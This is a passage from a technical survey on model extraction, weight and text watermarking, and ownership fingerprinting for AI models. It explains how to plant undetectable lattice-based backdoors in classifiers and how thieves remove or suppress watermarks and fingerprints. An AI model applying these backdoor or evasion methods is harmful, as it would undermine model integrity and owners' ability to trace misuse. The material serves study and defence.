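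A thief who wants to save queries can repeatedly pick the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet told apart. For 1,000 candidates, this rule never needs more than about 14 times the smallest possible number of queries.

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst instances, and Ajarra and Basu describe an easy one. The model is a linear classifier that answers −1 or 1 according to the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its decisions on x and −x are always opposite, so if the auditor may compare the two, their difference reveals the decision on x, and each bias probe is as informative as an ordinary query.

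Their experiments support a different kind of protection, because they could estimate fairness accurately while several candidate models still fitted all the responses. No amount of computing power can identify the right candidate from those responses, but the protection disappears if further queries rule out the others.

### Imitation without the weights

Exact recovery is hard, and many attackers don't need it. Chen and Fan distinguish copying every parameter from building a model that gives the same output on every input. Attackers can also aim for a model that usually agrees with the original, or one that performs the task equally well. They can use distillation for these last two goals, and their model may differ from the original in size and architecture.

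Imitation takes far fewer queries than exact recovery. Chen and Fan list imitation attacks that use less than one query per weight, need only labels and work on networks of any depth. Ito and colleagues' label-only recovery attack used about 390,000 queries per weight on its smallest targets. A language model's answers contain much more information than labels, since one answer can have hundreds of tokens, including a worked solution.

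Theory gives owners little assurance that their models can't be copied. Ajarra and Basu cite a 2025 theorem by Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra, which shows that an attacker who can choose how a text begins can learn any low-rank language model in polynomial time. A language model can be described by a table of probabilities, with a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation. The model is low-rank if a small number of rows generate all the others by addition and scaling. Real language models need not fit this description exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can copy them. The hardness theorem for pseudorandom networks rules out both imitation and exact recovery, but only for networks whose answers look like noise.

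Encryption doesn't prevent distillation, but an owner can make it slower or riskier by withholding probabilities and intermediate reasoning, limiting queries, or banning customers who train competing models. An imitator can still train on any answer that is good enough to sell.

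## Watermarks hidden in published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights and wants to watermark its text has to put the watermark in the weights. Controlling the random numbers that select the tokens doesn't work, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can replace that part of the program with an ordinary random number generator. The watermark also has to survive an attacker who has the whole file and can change any number in it.

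### Marks in cryptographic programs

Cryptographers first studied this problem for ordinary programs. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) showed how to mark programs that compute a pseudorandom function. Nobody can remove the mark and still compute the function correctly on even a small fraction of inputs. The scheme requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow to use. *Watermarking Cryptographic Functionalities from Standard Lattice Assumptions* (Kim and Wu, 2017) gave a scheme that relies on lattice problems instead.

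In *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices*, Kim and Wu later built a stronger scheme from punctured keys. A punctured key computes the function correctly on all but a few chosen inputs, whose correct outputs look random to anyone who has only that key.

1. The owner derives a list of special inputs, say 128 of them, from the function's key k.
2. The owner punctures k at those inputs and publishes a program that contains only the punctured key.
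3. To test a suspect program, the owner uses a secret trapdoor to recover k from it. This works for any program that computes the function correctly on almost all inputs.
4. The owner derives the special inputs again and declares the program marked if it gives a wrong value at every one of them.

To remove the mark, a thief must supply the correct value for at least one special input. If the values are 128 bits long, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−128. A method that did substantially better would break the security of the punctured keys, which relies on plain LWE.

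Using many special inputs prevents forgery. Someone who corrupts a random tenth of a program's outputs would hit a single special input one time in ten, but would hit all 128 with probability 10^−128. The special inputs don't have to be secret in this scheme, whereas in earlier lattice schemes an attacker who could query the detector could find the special input by binary search and erase the mark.

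*Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) notes that the proofs in this line of work show only that removing the mark makes the program fail on random inputs. A thief may not mind such failures in a language model, since a random input would be a string of gibberish.

### Functions that anyone can relearn

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no such scheme can exist for a function that an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker can rebuild the function from its values at random inputs. The marked program agrees with the original almost everywhere, so those values are almost certainly the same for both. The attacker therefore builds the same program they would have built from the unmarked original, and a sound detector must not flag it.

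Cryptographers watermark pseudorandom functions because nobody can learn these functions from examples. Useful models are much easier to imitate, so a watermark that leaves nearly all of a model's answers unchanged is not safe from someone who trains a copy on those answers.

The owner can avoid the theorem by letting the mark change the model's answers slightly on every input. A copy trained on those answers may inherit the mark. Christ and colleagues take this approach in their 2024 scheme. They cite experiments in which models trained on marked text learned to produce marked text, although further training destroyed the mark.

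### Gaussian noise in the output biases

A language model's last layer gives each token a score that includes a bias, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Adding 0.5 to a token's bias therefore multiplies its odds by about 1.65.

Christ and colleagues add an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation ε to every bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the secret key. If w is the list of original biases and z is the list in a suspect model, the owner computes the inner product

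score = (z − w) · Δ

In an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, let Δ = (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4). An unmodified marked copy has z − w = Δ and scores 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.51. An unrelated model that differs from the original by (0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1) scores −0.01, which is near zero because its differences are unrelated to the key.

For any model fixed before the owner draws the key, the score follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation ε‖z − w‖, where ‖z − w‖ is the length of the difference between z and w. The marked copy scores about ε²n, and its difference has length about ε√n, so its score is about √n standard deviations above 0. With 50,000 tokens, that is about 224 standard deviations.

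Suppose an attacker adds their own Gaussian noise, s times as strong as the mark. This doesn't change the expected score, but it makes the difference √(1 + s²) times as long, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls to √(n/(1 + s²)).

| Attacker's noise relative to the mark | Standard deviations above 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 224 |
| Equal | 158 |
| 2 times | 100 |
| 5 times | 44 |
| 50 times | 4.5 |

A threshold of 6 standard deviations would flag about one unmarked model in a billion. To bring a marked model's score below that threshold, an attacker would need to add noise about 37 times as strong as the mark. At ε = 0.5, noise that strong would typically change a token's odds by a factor of around 100 million, and the model would produce nonsense.

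The published detector instead compares the raw score with a fixed multiple of ε²n and rejects models too far from the marked one. The paper's soundness proof for this detector mistakenly takes the length of Δ to be about εn instead of ε√n. Dividing the score by its standard deviation, as above, avoids the problem.

### Reading the mark from text

The owner often sees only text from the suspect model. In that case, the detector adds up the key's entry for each distinct token in the text. The mark makes tokens with positive entries more likely, so the sum tends to be positive.

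If the model chooses among many plausible tokens, each distinct token contributes about ε² on average, with a standard deviation of about ε. After T distinct tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly ε√T. For ε = 0.5 and T = 100, this is 5, compared with 224 from the weights. The ratio is lower for real text because the context nearly determines many of the tokens.

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on answers of up to 300 tokens from two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the detector found the mark in at least 80% of answers for ε of 0.5 or more, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. When they added noise as strong as the mark to the larger model, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the detector still found the mark about half the time, but another language model rated the text 0 out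 of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

They also prove that the mark survives in text if an attacker changes only the biases, but the proof guarantees very little at the sizes they tested. It bounds the probability of missing the mark by roughly exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens in the text. For ε = 0.3, the bound is weak until T reaches about 125, and most of their answers had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

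### What the attacker must not know

Christ and colleagues' main theorem covers attacks much cleverer than adding random noise. Under the theorem, removing the mark from the biases requires a change of length about εn/√(log n), whereas adding it takes a change of only ε√n. At n = 50,000, the first is about 60 times the second, ignoring constants. The proof relies entirely on what the attacker doesn't know. It puts no limit on the attacker's computing power and doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard.

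An attacker who sees the marked biases must have no other information that makes some original values more plausible than others. The exact condition is that each original bias looks to the attacker like an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation ε, centred on the published value.

An attacker who knows the original biases can put them back. The watermark therefore doesn't protect an owner who has already released the unmarked model or who marks somebody else's public model.

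The same happens if the original biases were all zero. Many open models, including Llama and the OPT models used in the experiments, have no biases in their output layer, which is equivalent. The owner has to add biases to hold the watermark, and an attacker can delete them to restore the original model exactly.

The theorem fails if the attacker has even a rough idea of the biases' size. Suppose the attacker knows only that they vary around zero with standard deviation σ. Setting them all to zero removes the mark and produces a model at distance σ√n from the original. This contradicts the theorem's bound unless σ is about 60 times ε. For ε = 0.5, σ would have to be about 30, which is unrealistic for any sensible model because a typical bias would then change a token's odds by a factor of ten trillion.

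Zeroing large biases would damage the text somewhat, but the attacker could then retrain those 50,000 numbers on ordinary writing, which takes far less computation than training the model. The theorem holds when the attacker knows nothing about the marked numbers, so output biases are a poor choice. The same method can mark any other weights, but the owner then needs a different way to read the mark from text.

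### Fresh noise for every token

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, try to base unremovability on a hard problem instead. They add a new noise vector to the token scores at every step. Each vector is Gaussian noise G plus or minus εμ, where a coin flip decides the sign and μ is a secret direction spread evenly over k of the d tokens in the vocabulary. The detector averages the entries of G for the tokens that appear in the text.

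The hard problem is telling these noise vectors apart from plain Gaussian noise. It is a version of sparse mean estimation with contaminated data, where the goal is to estimate a d-dimensional average with only k nonzero entries when some samples come from a different source. An attacker with unlimited time needs about k·log d samples. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2020 that efficient algorithms need about k² samples if the k-BPC conjecture holds. For d = 100,000 and k = 100, the attacker with unlimited time needs roughly 1,200 samples, while an efficient algorithm needs roughly 10,000.

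The conjecture is a variant of planted clique. In that problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair of points in a network of n points is linked, then all the points in a hidden group are linked to each other, and the task is to detect that such a group was added. Like planted XOR, the conjecture is an average-case assumption with no known reduction from a worst-case problem. Trying all groups of about log n points finds the hidden group in quasi-polynomial time, so the assumption can't offer exponential security.

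Abdalla and Vershynin say that anyone who removes the mark must indirectly solve this problem, but their proof doesn't show it. Someone who worked out the noise vectors could subtract them and remove the mark. They would then hold the samples from which finding μ is hard, without having found it. The detector doesn't use μ either. What the proof does show is that no efficient attacker can learn a Gaussian distribution very close to that of the noise. (The paper gives the distance as at least 0.4, but the standard formula gives about 0.2.)

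The hardness and detection guarantees also don't both apply at realistic model sizes. The hardness result requires a text to have far fewer tokens than the vocabulary, but the detection theorem needs about 53 million tokens for a 1% false-positive rate, even if every token is completely unpredictable. The theorem's constants are deliberately loose, so detection should work on far shorter texts in practice.

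The main problem is that fixed weights can't produce fresh noise for each token, so a separate program has to add it, and a user who has that program can delete the step. The scheme could suit a service that shows users its token probabilities, but not a published model. The service would have to reuse the same noise when someone repeats a prompt, because averaging 100 answers with fresh noise would shrink the noise tenfold.

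### Ordinary fine-tuning

OpenStamp, a newer scheme, puts the mark in the output layer's weight matrix. It uses a fixed set of "green lists", each covering a quarter of the vocabulary. The model's internal state determines how strongly each list counts at a given step. The whole mark is one low-rank matrix, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns, and the owner adds it to the original weights before publishing. To test a text, the owner computes

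Λ = Σ log(q(token)/p(token))

where p and q are the probabilities under the original and marked models. For text from the original model, e^Λ averages exactly 1, so Λ reaches log 100 ≈ 4.6 at most 1% of the time. The original model has to stay secret, because anyone who had it could use it instead.

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2027; posted in November 2026) derives exact bounds on how much watermark evidence a change to the model can destroy. It measures a change by its span, the largest increase in any token's score minus the smallest. If the watermark has span D and the change has span R, the average evidence per token moves by at most D·tanh(R/4).

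For example, suppose that green tokens have half of the probability and the mark adds 1 to their scores. Their probability rises to 0.73, and each token adds 0.11 to Λ on average, or 7.1 over 64 tokens. Raising the other tokens' scores by only 0.27 halves that average. Raising them by 1 restores the original probabilities and lowers the average to −0.12.

In the two real models tested, a worst-case change with a span of about 0.4 would also halve the evidence. Actual modifications had average spans of 1 to 10, but most did little harm because they weren't aligned with the mark. The table shows how often the detector found the mark in 64 tokens.

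| Modification | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Setting 30% of weights to zero | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The fine-tuning used ordinary web text and LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices. It was not designed to attack the mark, and it left the marked output layer unchanged. It also made the models slightly better at predicting the test text. On Llama, it reduced the evidence for the mark by about 0.21 units per token, or 13.5 over the whole text. The scores still separated marked from unmarked text fairly well, so longer texts or a lower threshold would recover some detections.

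Shekhar and colleagues also devised a certificate that puts an upper limit on the probability of missing the mark after a given modification. At the sample sizes they used, that limit was 100% in all eight cases, including the unmodified models, which makes it correct but useless.

### Removal as a worst-case problem

Wurm (2026) studies how hard it is in general to remove a watermark in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. He considers watermarks made of key inputs, which lie outside the network's normal operating region and for which the owner has trained the network to produce unusual outputs. The problem is to decide whether some network with at most s neurons produces the same outputs as the original throughout the normal operating region but a different output on at least one key input.

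The question has the form "is there a network such that for all inputs ...?", which places it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP, if the weights have limited precision. Even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it requires comparing two networks on infinitely many inputs. Wurm conjectures that the problem is among the hardest at this level but proves only that it is no harder than this level allows. Even so, he writes that claims of provenance depend on an assumption about this level.

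Even if the conjecture about the formal problem is true, it gives owners little protection. Linear inequalities define the normal region, and every key input violates at least one of them. Suppose one inequality requires a pixel's brightness x to be at most 1, and a key input has x = 1.2. The thief can add a large multiple of max(0, x − 1) to the network's output, which changes the answer to the key input without affecting the normal region. This takes about one extra neuron per layer. By repeating it for every inequality, the thief can change the answers to all the key inputs without knowing the keys.

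Removal can therefore be hard only if the size limit s is tight, and a thief doesn't have to respect that limit. The thief's network also doesn't have to match the original exactly. Even if removal is hard in the worst case, it may still be easy for a particular network.

### A backdoor that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a lattice problem can hide a backdoor in published weights. A malicious trainer delivers a classifier that works normally but changes its answer whenever someone adds a secret vector to the input. An honest owner could use the same construction as a hidden watermark.

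The classifier uses random Fourier features. It computes

sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where the vectors gᵢ are Gaussian and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The malicious trainer instead draws each gᵢ from the layered distribution of homogeneous CLWE, shifted so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

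The proof is a short reduction. Suppose somebody can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one by reading all its weights. Given vectors that are either Gaussian or layered, a solver uses them as the gᵢ, trains the wᵢ in the usual way and asks that person whether the classifier is backdoored. The answer would solve CLWE, whose hardness rests on worst-case lattice problems. The mark is therefore undetectable even to someone with the weights and training data. The November 2026 attack on structured lattices doesn't affect this result. A second version, for ReLU networks, relies on the hardness of planted clique instead.

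To keep the change to the input small, s has only a few nonzero entries. Security depends on the number of these entries rather than on the size of the input.

This mark can prove ownership only once, because anyone who sees an input with and without the secret vector s can subtract one from the other to find s. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem by adding a circuit that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Seeing some valid inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But someone who reads the weights may notice the circuit and remove it.

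### The September 2026 implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE version using only the standard Python libraries NumPy and SciPy. Their main example has 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a secret vector with ten nonzero entries. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor. The secret vector changed 86.9% of answers, while a random vector changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance.

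According to the proof, the secret vector should change almost every answer. The observed rate was lower because the program used the largest errors its rules allowed. Each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ could differ from the half-integer by up to 0.1, and these errors added up over 1,200 features. After Collins and colleagues reduced this limit to 0.001, the secret vector changed at least 99.8% of answers.

None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored classifier from an honest one. This is weak evidence of security, because the tests check for general departures from a bell curve, not for hidden layers. Smaller errors also make CLWE easier to solve, and they did not try lattice reduction, the natural attack in so few dimensions. They say they chose their sizes, at most 128 inputs and 40 nonzero entries, for computational convenience and that these shouldn't be taken as secure. They also left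 out the hardness reduction, detectors that choose their queries step by step, and any test of whether the backdoor survives further training or noise added to the inputs.

### Removing a mark without finding it

An undetectable watermark can still be removed. For example, an owner could overwrite the last two bits of every 16-bit weight with pseudorandom bits generated from a secret key. If those bits are uniformly random in an unmarked model, nobody without the key can detect the watermark, but rounding the weights to 8 bits erases it.

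Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to neutralise their own backdoor. The user makes several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger s, inputs with and without s get nearly the same average. The user needs to know roughly how large s is, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. A trainer who knows the noise level can counter this by choosing a larger s.

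Sometimes the user does not need such a bound. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, and the model h agrees with f on 99% of random inputs. For any input x, the user draws a random vector r and computes h(x + r) − h(r). If r varies widely enough, both inputs look random, so the result equals f(x) at least about 98% of the time, even if x contains a trigger. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan developed this idea in 2024 in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their guarantees require the correct answers to have a simple structure, which few real tasks are known to have.

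A user with some unlabelled data can also draw new Gaussian vectors and train a new classifier on the old one's outputs. The new vectors are independent of s, so adding s no longer reverses all the cosines together.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, making it modestly larger, so that changing any single weight doesn't affect its output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to its separate effect, so it leaves the rewritten network unchanged. This protects the signature backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning. But a normal network changes during training, so the protection reveals that someone has altered the model. An attacker can also still train a new network on the model's answers.

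## Fingerprints that identify a stolen model

A company that suspects a rival of running its stolen model usually can't inspect the rival's weights, so it sends questions to the rival's service and looks for answers that an independently trained model would be very unlikely to give. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it after public testing of this kind in 2024 exposed it as an uncredited derivative of another open model (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*).

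### Natural and planted fingerprints

A natural fingerprint is a feature the model already has. An owner who can read the suspect's weights can compare them with the original. One method, HuRef, turns part of the weights into a picture, so that related models produce similar pictures. An owner with only query access can search for inputs that produce a strange answer. ProFLingo, for example, puts odd tokens before a simple question and adjusts them until the model answers that the Sun rises in the north.

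Natural fingerprints leave the model unchanged, so they can't make it worse. But Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, point out that anyone who can query the model can find such fingerprints and claim the model as their own. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) makes natural fingerprints more distinctive by selecting answers that the model is unlikely to give to the plain question but likely to give after a small change to the question. This excludes answers that many models share, but a rival claimant could still run the same search.

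To plant a fingerprint, the owner fine-tunes the model on secret question-and-answer pairs before releasing it. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and it usually lacks the kind of proofs that support some watermarks embedded in model weights.

### Letting a hash choose the answers

A dishonest accuser could ask a rival's model odd questions, record the replies and present them as a planted fingerprint. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) tries to prevent this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole string.

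1. The owner writes a list Q of ten questions, using either random tokens or natural questions that people rarely ask.
2. The owner compiles a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner applies the hash function SHA-256 to that question followed by all of Q and R.
4. The last byte of the result is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the answer from R.
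5. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each selected answer with a probability of at least 90%.
6. To claim a suspect model, the owner reveals Q and R. Anyone can recompute the answers and put the questions to the suspect.

The owner can't give one question a preferred answer, because rewording any question changes the hashes for all ten.

If an innocent model always answered from R, it would match one given question with probability 1/256 and all k questions with probability (1/256)^k. That is one in 65,536 for two questions and 2^−80 for ten. But a thief's changes may destroy some pairs, so Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. If p is the chance of matching one question, an innocent model passes with probability

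1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

For p = 1/256, this is about one in 1,500. Russinovich and colleagues use p = 1/1,000, which is higher than the rates they measured on unmarked models, and get about one in 22,000.

These figures assume that the claimant tries only one pair of lists. Suppose an accuser finds ten questions that an innocent model answers with entries from R. Reordering R changes every hash but none of the model's replies, and each new order has about one chance in 1,500 of producing two matches. An ordinary computer would find one that does in less than a second. The (1/256)^k bound, which Russinovich and colleagues say also covers adaptive attackers, applies only to matching all k answers. Requiring all ten matches would force the accuser to try about 2^80 orders, but an honest owner would then lose the claim if a single question-answer pair had disappeared.

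### Timestamps and false claims

The owner can rule out such after-the-fact searching by publishing a commitment, which is a hash of the fingerprint and a long random string, with a trusted timestamp. The random string keeps others from guessing the fingerprint, and the hash keeps the owner from replacing it later. If the timestamp is older than the suspect model, the owner can't have tailored the fingerprint to that model.

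Timestamps also help when a thief plants a second fingerprint in a stolen model, because the thief's commitment will be the later one. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by testing earlier versions of the model. If company A adapts a developer's model and company B adapts A's version, both the developer and A may find their fingerprints in B's model, but the developer can also show that its fingerprint is in A's model.

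A genuine timestamp can still support a false claim. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) studies accusers who prepare their evidence before the model they falsely accuse exists. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes on deliberately altered inputs. An accuser can use their own model to find such inputs, commit to them with a timestamp and wait for a competitor to release a model that makes the same mistakes.

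Choosing answers by hash doesn't fully prevent this either, because the accuser can keep reordering R before committing until two answers match what most models would output. A judge should therefore also test the questions on models known to be independent. If those models pass too, the suspect's pass is not evidence that it was stolen.

In a scheme by Xiong and colleagues, a registration authority, rather than the claimant, chooses the key and the test texts. An encoder with random weights derived from that key scrambles each text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble it. The judge uses a new text for each dispute, so a thief gains little by blocking the previous one. However, everyone has to trust the authority. The proof that observers can't work out the encoder also treats it as linear, even though linear functions are easy to recover from their outputs.

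### Proving a match without revealing the fingerprint

An owner who reveals a fingerprint in court also tells other thieves which questions to block. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that they know a fingerprint that fits a given commitment, and that the model with the given weights gives the required answers. The software turns the model's computation into a system of equations, and the owner proves that they know a solution.

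*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, the first complete system of this kind for neural networks. Its proof is about 128 bytes, and anyone can check it in under a second.

The zero-knowledge proof has to refer to particular weights. If the thief offers only a query service, the owner must send the secret question to the thief's server, where the thief can read it, so the proof hides the fingerprint from the public but not from the thief. The proof also has to include the timestamped commitment, or an accuser could present a newly discovered quirk of the model as a fingerprint.

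### A hashed filter for marks in the weights

An owner with access to the suspect model's weights can look for a mark in them. In the oldest method, the owner chooses a string of bits and a secret matrix K, then trains the model until multiplying K by a short list of averaged weights gives numbers whose signs spell the string. A thief can forge such a mark by choosing any string and calculating a K that extracts it from the unchanged weights. The thief can also overwrite the owner's mark by training a new string into the same weights.

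*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) addresses both attacks with a method called NeuralMark. The method hashes K to get the string b and also uses b to select the weights that carry the mark.

1. The owner writes the 256 bits of b repeatedly along the weights of a layer and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1.
2. The owner repeats this on the remaining weights. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 is left.
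3. The owner averages these weights into a shorter list, multiplies it by K and trains the model until the signs spell b.

With 16 weights and the owner's string b = 1010, two rounds of filtering leave weights 1, 5, 9 and 13. A thief whose string is 0110 gets weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, so the two marks don't overlap. In a large layer, after four rounds, a thief's filter would select about one in 16 of the weights the owner selected.

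The hash prevents forging because any change to K also changes the string that K has to extract. A random key matches about half of the 256 bits, while the detector requires 226. The chance of reaching that by luck is about 2^−126. (Yao and colleagues put it below 2^−128, which would take 227 matching bits.)

The hash doesn't guarantee that the mark survives overwriting, so Yao and colleagues tested whether it does on the image classifier ResNet-18. When they trained in a second mark with 1,000 times the original weighting, all the owner's bits survived. In one such test, the share of correct bits for three older methods fell to between 49% and 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Faster training erased the NeuralMark bits but also ruined the classifier's accuracy.

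Their largest text model was a version of GPT-2, and they did not test reordering the neurons. Reordering leaves a network's answers unchanged but moves the weights that the filter finds by position, so the owner would have to restore the original order before reading the mark. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, address this with a mark built from products of weight matrices. These products stay the same even if a thief multiplies one matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse. To undo reordering, the detector matches each row of the suspect model's token table to the most similar row of the original. Guo and colleagues report that the mark survived these changes, as well as fine-tuning and quantisation (rounding the weights), on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

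### How many planted answers survive

Cryptography can show that an owner fixed the answers in advance, but it can't ensure that a modified model still gives those answers. The evidence that planted prompt-answer pairs survive modification comes entirely from experiments.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality. With ordinary questions and random answers, quality dropped sharply beyond 256 pairs. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, sets aside the most likely next tokens, which together hold 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the three most likely that remain. The answer is unusual but sensible, so the model doesn't have to change much to learn it.

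| Change to the marked Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs planted | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 1,024 | 77% |
| The same fine-tuning | 8,192 | More than 60% |
| Averaging its weights equally with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 61% |
| Averaging with only 20% of the weight on the marked model | 1,024 | About 11% |
| Adding instructions before each question | 1,024 | 55%, or 98.5% if the owner had trained for this |

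An innocent model can match each of these answers with an average probability of up to 1/3, so the owner needs many pairs. If the owner asks 200 questions and flags any model that matches more than 100 answers, then by the paper's bound the test would flag an innocent model at most about once in 67,000 tries. The equally averaged model would match about 122 answers and almost certainly be flagged.

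Many pairs also help against customers who compare their differently marked copies and refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues plant each pair in a random 24% of the copies. With 2,048 pairs, the copies of three colluding customers have about 29 pairs in common, which comparing the copies doesn't expose. In simulations with 2,048 copies, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three colluders when there were more than 2,048 pairs.

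Russinovich and colleagues tested Chain & Hash on several models with up to 13 billion parameters. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered the probability of the planted answers by less than 2.5%. Paraphrasing the questions with GPT-4o lowered that probability from 99% to 79%. Paraphrasing the answers left two matches out of ten, the minimum needed to claim ownership.

After fine-tuning, most models could still be identified within a few rounds of questions, but one took 270 rounds when it also had to begin every reply with "ANSWER:". A test that long is weak evidence. If an unrelated model matches by chance once in 1,000 replies, it has about a 72% chance of passing after 270 rounds of all ten questions.

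Fingerprints can also fail when instructions change the model's style. When Russinovich and colleagues told a model with Perinucleus fingerprints to talk like a pirate, fewer than 10% of its planted answers survived. A different training setting raised the share to about 90%, but the model then followed its instructions less reliably.

### Hosts that filter questions and suppress answers

A thief who runs the stolen model can also change its replies before anyone sees them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume the thief has the weights and knows the method but not the secret pairs. They attacked ten schemes on Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

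Planted answers tend to have suspiciously high probabilities. The thief's program can detect this, block the most likely token and its close spellings, and make the model choose another. Training the fingerprint less strongly doesn't help, because ordinary fine-tuning then erases it more easily. Natural fingerprints made of odd tokens are even easier to stop. The thief can use a small language model to measure how improbable each question is, and refuse to answer the least probable ones.

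| Fingerprint | How the thief hides it | Fingerprint questions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | Blocks overconfident answers | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Blocks overconfident answers | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Refuses improbable questions | 100% |
| EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels | Blocks words that recur across several draft answers | 94% |
| A text watermark used only on one topic | Learns and avoids the favoured words | 65% |

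For most schemes, the thief's model kept at least 90% of its benchmark performance. The results also depend on how strictly the owner checks answers. When the owner accepted a Chain & Hash answer anywhere in the reply, about six of the 128 planted pairs (5%) still matched. That could be strong evidence if unrelated models match only one question in 1,000, but accepting answers anywhere also makes accidental matches more common.

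The topic watermark held up best because it doesn't rely on a fixed answer. The model slightly favours certain words when it discusses a chosen topic, such as health, and the owner tests for this statistically. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that such a fingerprint survived every test on three models, including paraphrasing and fine-tuning on French conversations. The attack by Nasery, Contente and colleagues weakened the evidence from each answer, raising the typical probability that chance alone would produce the result from about 10^−11 to 0.05. An owner could still combine evidence from many answers, unless the thief recognised the topic and blocked it.

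Newer schemes also avoid relying on exact answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) plants a group of related meanings by editing one layer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) plants a characteristic way of organising answers. It identified the marked model in all 57 test cases, including after quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning and distillation, and flagged none of the unmarked models tested. In distillation, the fingerprint carried over to the new model even when only 5% of the training examples came from the marked topic.

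A thief can also combine the stolen model's output with that of other models. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) develops two such attacks, one that filters individual tokens and one that checks whole sentences.

### No lattice-based fingerprints so far

No fingerprinting scheme from 2025 or 2026 appears to rest on LWE or another lattice problem. Chain & Hash and iSeal use SHA-256, and NeuralMark uses the related function SHAKE-256. The November 2026 attack on structured lattices therefore doesn't affect them. Zero-knowledge proofs as short as ZKROWNN's rely on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge them.

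Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) come closest to a lattice-based scheme in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They use the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues to watermark models and trace unauthorised copies, and note that post-quantum components would also work. An owner could therefore choose a lattice signature such as ML-DSA. However, their guarantees for watermarking and tracing assume that an attacker can only query the model, so they don't cover a thief who has its weights.

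The CLWE backdoor that Collins and colleagues implemented does rest on a lattice problem, but they gave no procedure for claiming ownership with it.

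## Text watermarks from pseudorandom codes

Christ, Gunn and Zamir published the first undetectable text watermark in 2023. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography depends on them. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function F, and the watermark uses F to produce the random numbers that select the tokens.

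1. The program writes the opening of an answer with ordinary randomness, until the opening has so much entropy that it will almost certainly never occur again.
2. For each later position i, the program applies F to the opening and i, and uses the result as the random number for that token.
3. The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every possible end point. Each time, it recomputes the numbers and tests whether the remaining text fits them better than chance would allow.

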